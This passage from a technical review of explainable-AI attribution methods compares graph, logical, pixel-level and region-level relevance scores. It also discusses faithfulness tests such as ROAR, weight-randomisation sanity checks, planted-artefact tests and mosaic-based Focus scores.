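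GNN-LRP also works on image networks if each grid position is treated as a node. VGG-16 was already known to recognise dumbbells partly by the arm holding them. GNN-LRP showed that the network combined the two in its fifth block of layers, where walks from both converged near the wrist. In the third and fourth blocks, the walks stayed within the arm or within the dumbbell. An ordinary heatmap could highlight the arm and the dumbbell but not show at what stage the network combined them.

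Schnake and colleagues also added nodes to an empty graph in the order given by each explanation and averaged the network's output over the steps, where a higher average is better. On VGG-16, GNN-LRP scored 14.04, ordinary LRP scores for single nodes 13.18 and a random order 7.90. Scoring walks therefore helped, but single-node scores already gave most of the improvement over random order. On the sentiment network, GNNExplainer scored slightly higher than GNN-LRP (20.23 against 20.05).

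The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. Under the definition in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2022), a network with M nodes and L layers has up to M^(L+1) walks, so 20 nodes and three layers give up to 160,000. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) avoids scoring them all by using algorithms that find the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time, exactly for walks between neurons and approximately for walks between nodes.

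### Symbolic XAI and logical statements

Symbolic XAI scores statements such as "x2 is present and x3 is absent". *Towards Symbolic XAI* first splits the output into one term for each set of inputs. These terms can be joint effects calculated from masked inputs, or they can come from GNN-LRP. With GNN-LRP, a set's term is the total relevance of all walks that visit every node in the set and no others. A statement's score is the sum of the terms for the sets that make it true.

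For F = 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the only nonzero terms are 2 for x1 alone and 1 for x2 and x3 together.

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| x2 | 1 |
| x2 AND x3 | 1 |
| x2 AND NOT x3 | 0 |
| NOT x2 | 2 |

The score of 0 means that x2 contributes nothing without x3, and the score of 2 is the output when x2 is absent. Dividing each term by the size of its set would give x2 its Shapley value of 0.5. AND and NOT are enough to express any logical relationship, including XOR.

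In the sentence "That was not bad", LRP gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". Symbolic XAI gave a high score to the two words together and low scores to each word without the other.

Symbolic XAI can also search for the statement that best summarises a prediction, by comparing where each statement is true with where the terms are large. In 36 film-review sentences of the form "A but B", where the halves have opposite sentiments and B has the sentiment of the whole, the best statements mostly required words from B to be present and words from A to be absent. This suggested that the model, a version of the language model BERT, largely ignored A. On 410 such sentences, the model was right 84.63% of the time with the full sentence and 84.39% with B alone. This fits the explanation, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that the model made the same predictions in both cases.

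### The normalized relevance measure

In June 2026, Xiong and colleagues proposed a common definition for these scores. Their normalized relevance measure starts from walks between neurons and sets the total relevance of all walks to one. The relevance of any group of neurons is the sum of the relevance of the walks that pass through it.

To calculate a walk's relevance, one first divides the amounts that each neuron passes down by their sum, so that each neuron's shares add up to one. One then multiplies the shares along the walk by each other and by the output neuron's share of the total. In the two-layer network, this is the same as dividing 2, 1, 4 and −2 by 5.

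| | h1 | h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| x2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The table works like a joint probability table. Each inner cell is a joint relevance, such as 0.8 for x1 and h2, and each row or column total is a marginal relevance. Dividing a cell by its row or column total gives a conditional relevance, so the relevance of x1 given h1 is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

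Several existing methods are sums over particular walks. An ordinary LRP score sums over all walks from one input to the chosen output. Concept relevance propagation includes only those that also pass through a chosen hidden neuron. In Symbolic XAI, the score of "NOT x2" sums over the walks that never visit x2. A single backward pass can compute any of these sums by setting the relevance of all excluded neurons to zero during the pass. For networks with connections that skip layers, Xiong and colleagues add imaginary copies of neurons to the layers in between.

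The definition also makes it possible to search for the most relevant combination. Picking the most relevant neuron in one layer and then its best partner can miss that combination. In the table, h1 is the most relevant hidden unit and x1 is its best partner, with a joint relevance of 0.4, but x1 and h2 have a joint relevance of 0.8.

### Where the analogy with probability fails

The relevance of x1 given h2 is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and that of x2 given h2 is −1. They add up to one, as conditional probabilities would, but probabilities can't be negative or greater than one. The 2 means that x1 contributed twice h2's final value, and x2 cancelled half of that contribution, so the 2 isn't the fraction of h2's relevance that came from x1.

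When some relevance is negative, adding a neuron from another layer can increase joint relevance. For example, h2 alone has a relevance of 0.4, and adding x1 raises the joint relevance to 0.8. This contradicts Xiong and colleagues' claim that adding such a neuron reduces joint relevance, just as adding a condition reduces a joint probability.

The rule that a joint relevance equals the conditional relevance times the marginal one can fail when the marginal relevance is zero. If the output were h1 + h2, the walks from x2 would carry 1 and −1, so x2 would have a marginal relevance of zero, and the framework would set any relevance conditional on x2 to zero. The rule would then give x2 and h1 a joint relevance of zero, but their actual joint relevance would be 0.25. Probability does not have this problem, because an event with zero probability also has zero joint probability with any other event.

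The positive-only rule avoids these problems. It gives the four walks relevances of 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, which are valid probabilities but don't show that x2 lowered h2.

The epsilon rule reduces noise by letting some relevance disappear. Normalization undoes this, because dividing a neuron's shares by their sum cancels ε and restores the basic rule's shares, along with the noise.

To show why normalization matters, Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. Each sequence had 100 steps, and only step 80 determined the class. Normalized relevance singled out that step, while unnormalized relevance gave enormous scores to the earliest steps. But the researchers had chosen settings of the alpha-beta rule that multiply the total relevance by 1.5 at each step backwards. The rule's usual settings conserve relevance, so the test supports conserving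 relevance, which most LRP rules already aim to do.

### Channel pairs in VGG-16

In their main experiments, Xiong and colleagues looked for pairs of channels (feature maps) in the last two convolutional layers of VGG-16 that together carry the most relevance for the correct class. They used the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, so negative relevance could arise only in the fully connected layers above.

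They show the top pair's heatmap for three photographs. It concentrated on the head or eye of a bird, the fins of a group of whales, and the body of a tench, a freshwater fish. The standard LRP heatmaps did not single out these parts because they add up the relevance from all channels.

Many channels in VGG-16 respond to similar things, so the researchers also grouped positions with similar activity into eight clusters per layer. They looked for the most relevant pairs of clusters between the first and last blocks of the network. In a picture of one goldfish above another, the first pair covered the upper fish's body, the third covered the lower fish's body, and the fifth covered the upper fish's tail and fins. The second and fourth covered the background, which a standard heatmap would have merged with the rest.

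The faithfulness test removes groups of neurons and measures their joint effects with the previous section's masking formula. In the two-layer network, the joint effects for the four walks are 2, 1, 2 and −2, while the LRP relevances are 2, 1, 4 and −2. The third walk, from x1 through h2, differs because removing x1 can't push h2 below zero.

The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and these measured effects, where 1 is perfect agreement. The first two rows are for a small network that classifies MNIST digits, and the other rows are averages over 100 ImageNet pictures.

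| Groups scored | Normalized measure | Sum of LRP scores | Removing all groups at once | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pairs of neurons | 0.947 | 0.457 | 0.196 | 0.151 |
| MNIST, triples | 0.447 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| VGG-16, pairs of channels | 0.528 | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| VGG-16, pairs of clusters | 0.399 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.162 |

The normalized measure did best in every row, but none of the baselines is designed to isolate what groups contribute together. Two add up separate scores, and removing all the groups at once mixes their individual effects with their joint effect. Its large leads are therefore unsurprising, and its lead for clusters is small. The correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 on VGG-16 also leave much of the measured effect unexplained.

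The normalized measure's practical advantage is speed. The last two convolutional layers have 512 channels each, giving 262,144 pairs, and measuring every joint effect directly would take at least one run of the network per pair. The normalized measure needs only 512 partial backward passes, because each pass scores one channel of the last layer paired with every channel of the layer below.

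## Pixel scores and region scores compared

A heatmap colours every pixel, even when the method has scored only a few regions. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a saliency map as showing each pixel's contribution. But in a LIME heatmap, all the pixels in a superpixel share one score, so the map doesn't show which of them mattered.

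Attribution methods get their regions in three ways. With LIME and KernelSHAP, the software or the user divides the image before the calculation starts. Grad-CAM takes its regions from the network's grid, regardless of what the image contains. XRAI scores single pixels first and then groups them. If a region is badly drawn, an XRAI user can regroup the same pixel scores, but a LIME user has to run the model again on new masks.

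### Adding up pixels and scoring a region

As noted in the section on SHAP, a region's score need not equal the sum of its pixels' scores, and the size of the difference depends on the method. One example is the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros and with x2 and x3 forming a region.

| Method | x2 and x3 scored separately, then added | x2 and x3 scored as one region |
|---|---|---|
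| Removing one unit at a time | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 2/3 |

For the Shapley value, the gap grows with the size of the region. If the output is the product of 99 pixels inside a region and one outside it, the pixels' scores add up to 0.99, while the region scores 0.5 as a single player. A gap appears only when a joint effect involves at least two inputs inside the region and at least one outside. The product x2·x3 involves no input outside the region, so the region scores 1 either way.

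In integrated gradients, a region's score equals the sum of its pixels' scores. This follows from the chain rule, because all the inputs move together along the line from the baseline. Integrated gradients is therefore a convenient starting point for a method that groups pixels after scoring them.

### XRAI and the case for grouping pixels

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) argue in *XRAI* that integrated gradients is unreliable for single pixels but more reliable for regions. They built test functions of two pixel values that equal 1 when both values are 127 and fall sharply when either one changes, so both pixels matter equally at that point. Elsewhere, the functions have random values below 0.5 on a grid, with a smooth surface between them. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the two pixels a score of zero because the line from the baseline to that point passes through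 these random areas.

Completeness fixes the sum of the two pixels' scores, so grouping the pixels removes the arbitrary division between them. In a photograph, completeness fixes only the total over the whole image, so a single region's sum can depend on the path. Grouping may still help. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the pixel scores for "cat" had mixed signs, but their sum was positive in the box around the cat and negative in the box around the dog.

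XRAI has four steps:

1. Divide the image into segments six times, using settings that produce different segment sizes, and widen each segment by 5 pixels to include the edges around it.
2. Score every pixel with integrated gradients, using both a black and a white baseline.
3. Select the segment that adds the most attribution per unit of area.
4. Repeat step 3 until the selected segments cover the image or none are left. The order of selection ranks the regions.

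The two baselines solve the black-cat problem from the first section, because a black pixel differs as much as possible from a white baseline. Using six overlapping segmentations makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

Kapishnikov and colleagues report that XRAI did better than several other methods on ImageNet, including Grad-CAM and ordinary integrated gradients. But grouping pixels into regions also hides information, because XRAI gives a low rank both to a region whose strong positive and negative scores cancel and to a region that had no effect on the network's output.

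### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied conflicts between attribution methods. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

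The interviewees typically looked at the five to ten highest-scoring features. They saw a disagreement when two methods chose different top features (21 people), gave the same features different signs (19) or ranked them in a different order (18). Some also compared particular features, such as salary and credit score (16). Almost all (24) thought that score sizes were not comparable between methods.

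The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The four datasets contained records of criminal defendants (7 features), loan applications (20 features), news sentences and photographs. The researchers counted eight models, ranging from logistic regression to the image network ResNet-18.

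For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, possibly because it has more features, which allow more rankings. It was stronger still on text, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement could depend strongly on the granularity of the scores.

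The two pairs differ in method as well as granularity, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity. LIME and KernelSHAP run almost the same regression, whereas integrated gradients measures contributions relative to a baseline and SmoothGrad measures sensitivity to small changes. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed strongly on the tabular data, where there were no pixels. The regions also made agreement easier because they were the object outlines supplied with the PASCAL VOC photographs. A better test would add up the integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scores within the same outlines and compare the totals.

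In the last part of the study, 25 people (13 from universities and 12 from industry) compared pairs of explanations for the defendants' data. For each pair of methods, the researchers had chosen the case with the highest rank correlation. In 68% of their answers, participants still said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

Participants shown two disagreeing explanations could choose one of them or answer "it depends", and they chose "it depends" 38% of the time. KernelSHAP was the most popular method, chosen in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input was the least popular, at 7.0%. Participants often justified their choice by the method's theory or publication date (33%), their own intuition about the features (32%), or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

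Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way of resolving the conflict. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, but people may often choose between explanations by habit and intuition.

### Changing the regions but not the method

Several studies isolate the effect of the unit being scored by keeping the method fixed. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) ran LIME with four segmentation algorithms on a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 correctly classified infected cells, they compared LIME's top superpixel with an area that people had marked as the sign of infection.

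| Segmentation | Average overlap (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Tuning Quickshift raised the overlap by 0.37, more than the difference between any two of the tuned algorithms, so the settings mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm. But the researchers tuned the segmentations to maximise this overlap, which measures agreement with people and doesn't directly test what the network used.

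*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) repeats the experiment on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. It compares superpixels with rectangular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Stability is the rank correlation between repeated runs. Insertion restores the regions in order of importance and measures the network's confidence, so higher is better. Deletion masks them in the same order, so lower is better.

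| Regions | Stability | Fit of the linear model (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

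Stability fell as the number of regions rose, because LIME has to estimate more scores from the same number of masks. The text boxes did best on insertion and deletion, but part of their lead probably comes from how the test masks the page. With text boxes alone, the background is never masked, so the network always receives a more normal page. When the background was added as one extra region, insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179, although the text boxes were unchanged.

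The text boxes were most clearly useful for finding a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier work had shown that networks rely on them. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15, and it ranked about 39th on average in the other 10. SLIC had merged the small code with its surroundings, which diluted its score.

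Large units can hide differences in other kinds of data too. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) varies the size of the patches it scores in signals used to diagnose machine faults. With medium patches, the method could distinguish a component of the signal that indicated the fault from one that didn't, but with the largest patches it could not.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They compared a 7 by 7 grid with about 49 SLIC superpixels, and one score per region with blended pixel scores, in which each pixel gets a weighted average of the scores of nearby regions. To measure explanation quality, they removed pixels from least to most important, then in the opposite order, and took the difference in the network's average confidence, with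 a larger difference indicating a better explanation.

| Score calculation | Grid, region scores | Grid, pixel scores | SLIC, region scores | SLIC, pixel scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15.0% | 16.8% | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| SHAP | 14.6% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 18.3% |
| RISE | 15.8% | 17.8% | 18.0% | 18.8% |

RISE scores a region by the average output when that region is visible. Switching from the grid to SLIC raised the region scores by 2.2 to 2.9 points, whereas the three calculations differed by at most 1.2 points on the same regions. If a paper compares LIME and RISE using different segmentations, the results may therefore mostly reflect the segmentations. The pixel scores also did better, but this doesn't show that finer measurements are better, because the method never masks a pixel by itself and the pixel scores are just smoothed region scores.

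Superpixels do not always perform better, however. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies attribution methods to a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. Two of the methods work in almost the same way. Each hides one unit at a time and records the change in the detector's output, but one hides square patches and the other blurs superpixels. The table gives two measures for each method. The first is the average drop in output when the highest-scoring areas are removed, minus the drop for a random map. The second is the overlap with the area that an editing tool was asked to change.

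| | Square patches | Superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Drop beyond random, 200 edited photographs | 0.176 | 0.135 |
| Drop beyond random, 60 fully generated images | 0.113 | 0.037 |
| Overlap with the edited area (average precision) | 0.256 | 0.424 |
| Seconds per map | 44.9 | 5.3 |

Removing the squares affected the detector more than removing the superpixels, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The superpixels matched the edited objects better, but this is weak evidence because a blob in the centre of the picture scored 0.462 on the same measure without using the detector. The removal test is also limited, because on an earlier version of the detector, filling the removed areas with an average colour instead of a blur changed whether the superpixel methods did better or worse.

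### Regions drawn by hand

If automatic regions cut through objects, a person can draw better ones. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline an area or upload a mask. The software then divides the inside and outside of the outline into superpixels separately, so no superpixel crosses it. The user can choose a different number of superpixels for each side, for example to examine a skin lesion in more detail than the healthy skin around it.

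The researchers tested LIMEcraft's stability by adding noise to ten images of handwritten digits. With strong noise, LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's, partly because the hand-drawn outline stayed the same while LIME recomputed its regions for each noisy image.

LIMEcraft also lets the user change an area's colour, shape or position and see how the prediction changes. In one example, a network labelled a skin lesion as a mole with a probability of 55%. After a change of colour, it labelled the lesion as a benign keratosis with a probability of 99.8%. A high score for the lesion would have shown that the network used that area, but not that it relied so heavily on colour.

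Drawing regions by hand takes extra work, and it also makes the explanation depend partly on what the user already expects to matter. Hryniewska and colleagues point out that people won't outline a lesion they haven't noticed.

### Finer class activation maps

Earlier layers have smaller cells, but Grad-CAM is less accurate there. Early feature maps respond to edges in both the object and the background, and Grad-CAM gives each map a single weight, so it cannot keep the object's edges and discard the background's.

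*LayerCAM* gives every cell its own weight, which is its gradient if positive and zero otherwise:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σk ReLU(∂y/∂Ak(i, j)) · Ak(i, j) )

LayerCAM is HiResCAM without the negative gradients. It is designed to locate objects more precisely than the last layer's small grid allows. It works better than Grad-CAM in early layers, but gradients become noisier as they pass back through a deep network.

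FG-CAM, a method by Qiu and colleagues, avoids using gradients from early layers. It weights the last layer's feature maps as Grad-CAM or Score-CAM would, passes their values down one layer at a time with LRP's positive-only rule, and adds them up at the chosen layer. It can continue down to single pixels, using LRP's box rule for the final step. Like Guided Grad-CAM, it combines a coarse map with finer detail.

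They compared the methods at three layers of VGG-16 with the kind of test used for Score-CAM. The test blurs the lower-scoring half of the pixels and measures how far the class probability falls, with a smaller fall being better.

| Cells in the map | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LayerCAM | FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 by 14 | 44.53% | 32.63% | 24.25% | 18.69% |
| 28 by 28 | 72.89% | 51.24% | 27.32% | 19.55% |
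| 56 by 56 | 83.80% | 57.06% | 30.76% | 19.65% |

Each column keeps the method fixed and varies the size of the cells. No method improves as its cells get smaller. Grad-CAM gets much worse, LayerCAM gets moderately worse and FG-CAM hardly changes. FG-CAM's finest map has 16 times as many scores as its coarsest but does slightly worse. The test always keeps half of the picture, so it may not be sensitive enough to detect the benefit of fine detail. Much of the added detail could also be the same for every class because of the positive-only rule.

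Kuturin and colleagues tested LayerCAM on a detector built on a vision transformer. LayerCAM was not clearly better than a random map on either edited or fully generated images, so its results on convolutional networks may not carry over to newer models.

### Which unit helps people

Many researchers assume that people understand regions more easily than single pixels. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) argues that single pixels usually mean nothing to a person, so a concept can be hard to recognise in a pixel heatmap. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement of what people understand.

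In the LIMEcraft user study, twenty people used LIME and LIMEcraft to examine an image classifier on five pictures, and on average they rated LIMEcraft higher on every question. The ratings differed most on superpixel boundaries and the ability to change the number of superpixels. Participants disagreed about whether editing the images made the model's weaknesses easier to find, and about whether they would use the tool again. The study measured opinions, not whether people found more faults. It also compared two kinds of regions, so it cannot show whether regions are better than pixels.

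Regions can be hard to interpret too. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) uses XRAI to explain a model that predicts whether an element on a phone screen is tappable. In the user evaluation, people needed practice to get the full benefit of the heatmaps. A bright region may not be tappable itself. It might be text beside a button, and the model would no longer classify the button as tappable if that text were missing. XRAI's values are also not comparable between screens, so equally bright regions on two screens may not have had the same influence.

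Pihlgren and Främling note that nobody knows whether a higher score on their faithfulness measure makes an explanation more useful to people. They also doubt that such measures can fairly compare maps of large regions with maps of edges and textures, because people probably interpret the two kinds of map differently.

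## Tests of whether the scores reflect the model

Researchers rarely have a correct explanation to compare a heatmap with. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew which pixels mattered to a network would not need an attribution method. Even complete knowledge of the model may not determine the correct scores. The methods divide the credit for the product in 2·x1 + x2·x3 differently, although the whole formula is known. Outlines of objects drawn by people can't serve as the correct explanation either, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks.

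Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They alter the input and see whether the output responds as the scores imply, damage the network and see whether the scores change, or train a network whose behaviour they know in advance and see whether the scores match it. Deng and colleagues report that no such test is widely accepted as objective and that different tests often lead to very different conclusions.

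### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Many faithfulness tests mask units from the highest attribution score to the lowest (deletion) or restore them in the same order (insertion). An attribution rates better if the model's target score falls quickly during deletion or rises quickly during insertion.

In the running example, deleting the inputs in the order x1, x2, x3 lowers the output from 3 to 1, then to 0, where it stays. Deleting them in the order x2, x3, x1 gives 2, 2 and 0. The output falls faster with the first order, as it should. But the test uses only the ranking of the scores, so scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 do as well as scores of 2, 1 and 1, which count the product twice.

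A more serious problem, which also affects LIME, is that masked images are unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet with the ResNet-50 network by replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour.

| Network | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Intact | 76.68% |
| Original | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| Retrained on damaged images | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

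The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information, since a new network could learn to use it. The original network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on. An ordinary deletion test cannot separate this effect from the loss of important pixels.

Their remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
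2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A larger drop in accuracy counts in the method's favour. The researchers first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, deleting features in this order quickly lowered the accuracy, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, the accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

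On photographs of everyday objects, birds and food, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute heatmaps from many noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes their variance. The study did not include LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM or LRP.

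*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR to test some of these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better, but the researchers suspected that its smooth maps gave it an advantage. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, it did about as well as Grad-CAM.

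*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias related to blurriness in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. If the pixels removed based on a map are scattered, a retrained network can use their neighbours instead, whereas a blurry map leads to the removal of a whole area at once. Grad-CAM's good result is therefore weak evidence that its scores are more faithful.

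Retraining also means that the test examines a new network instead of the original. Suppose a model uses x1 and ignores x2, an exact copy of x1. A faithful explanation ranks x1 first, but a network retrained without x1 would learn to use x2 and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, which is partly why they test several levels of removal. ROAR measures which inputs carry information about the label, and these may differ from the inputs the original network used.

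### Randomised weights

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

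| Method | Change when the upper layers are randomised |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Clear change |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the image's outlines stay visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none |

The results for integrated gradients depend on how one compares the maps. When the comparison included the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When it used absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and people could still make out the bird in the picture. Integrated gradients and gradient times input multiply gradients by the input, so the shapes in the image remain visible whatever the gradient is. The effect was strongest on handwritten digits, where the background is zero.

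Guided backpropagation gave maps that resembled the output of an edge detector. In the shuffled-label test, it still assigned positive relevance to most of a digit. Randomising the lower layers distorts its maps, but it is insensitive to randomising the higher ones. Adebayo and colleagues therefore published an erratum withdrawing their earlier statement that it ignores the weights completely. Its insensitivity to the higher layers is consistent with the proof by Sixt and colleagues that LRP's positive-only rules lose information about later layers. The 2018 study did not test LIME, SHAP or LRP directly.

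Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the size of the change to rank methods. Most of them had helped to develop LRP, which does poorly on that ranking. One of their objections concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two maps A and B are. It is the product of two fractions:

(2·μA·μB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1)

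(2·σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)

Here μ and σ² are a map's mean and variance in a small patch, σAB is the covariance of the two maps, and C1 and C2 are small constants. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the second fraction very small. A method that returned pure noise would therefore appear to respond perfectly to randomisation, and the same effect improves the scores of noisy gradient maps.

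They also object that a faithful map should not change completely. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a patch of grass that the lower layers do not respond to still cannot affect the output. Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues consider two equally large groups of neurons that feed into a neuron with random weights. They prove that if every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. In networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer may barely alter the output.

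Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. The success of guided backpropagation casts doubt on the blurring test too, because the maps this method produces hardly depend on the upper layers. A method may do well on the test just by highlighting conspicuous edges, when those edges usually belong to the object.

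They still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the weights at all. But a method that fails the check may still depend on the weights. They cite *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) as evidence that some failures come from the choice of task.

### Planted artefacts

Researchers can know part of what a correct attribution map should show by training a network to rely on a feature they planted. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so a faithful map should highlight the background.

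The test compared the maps with two versions of the correct map, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means identical. The first spreads all the relevance evenly over the background. The second follows the pattern the method itself produces for the background without an animal.

| Method | Even background | Method's own background pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
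| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

A random map scored almost zero, so all four of the better-known methods detected the artefact. But the numbers do not rank the methods reliably. VarGrad's maps were the same in both versions, yet it came first of 15 methods on one and second to last on the other. Even if we know that a network uses the background, we do not know how the attribution scores should be spread over it. The second version also gives each method a different target, so a high score partly shows that the method is consistent with itself.

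The methods were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a training set and compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map of the same picture from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little indication of which labels were wrong.

### Mosaic images

A mosaic test can also partly check whether the scores reflect the model, without altering the network or the pixels. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, put four pictures in a two-by-two grid, two from the target class and two from other classes. Their Focus score is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the two target pictures, so a map that ignores the class scores about 0.5. Grad-CAM's average fell from 0.94 to 0.49 when the researchers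 replaced a trained VGG-16 with one whose weights were random.

The table gives the average Focus scores for VGG-16. The museum task is to identify the material or technique of an artwork.

| Method | Cats and dogs | Museum objects | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| LRP | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
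| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

LIME and LRP did best on cats and dogs, where the network was almost always right, and Grad-CAM held up better on the harder tasks. LIME was too slow to run on the last two tasks. The test measures only whether relevance falls in the right quarter of the image, so it doesn't penalize Grad-CAM for being coarse.

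Integrated gradients may look worse than it is because Focus discards negative scores, so they no longer cancel positive ones. That cancellation made the method's totals informative in XRAI's picture of a cat and a dog.

A low Focus score can also result from a fault in the network rather than in the explanation. When the target was "peacock", some relevance fell on the round patch on an iguana's jaw, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. If the network confuses the patch with an eyespot, the map correctly highlights the iguana. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to look for biases in models.

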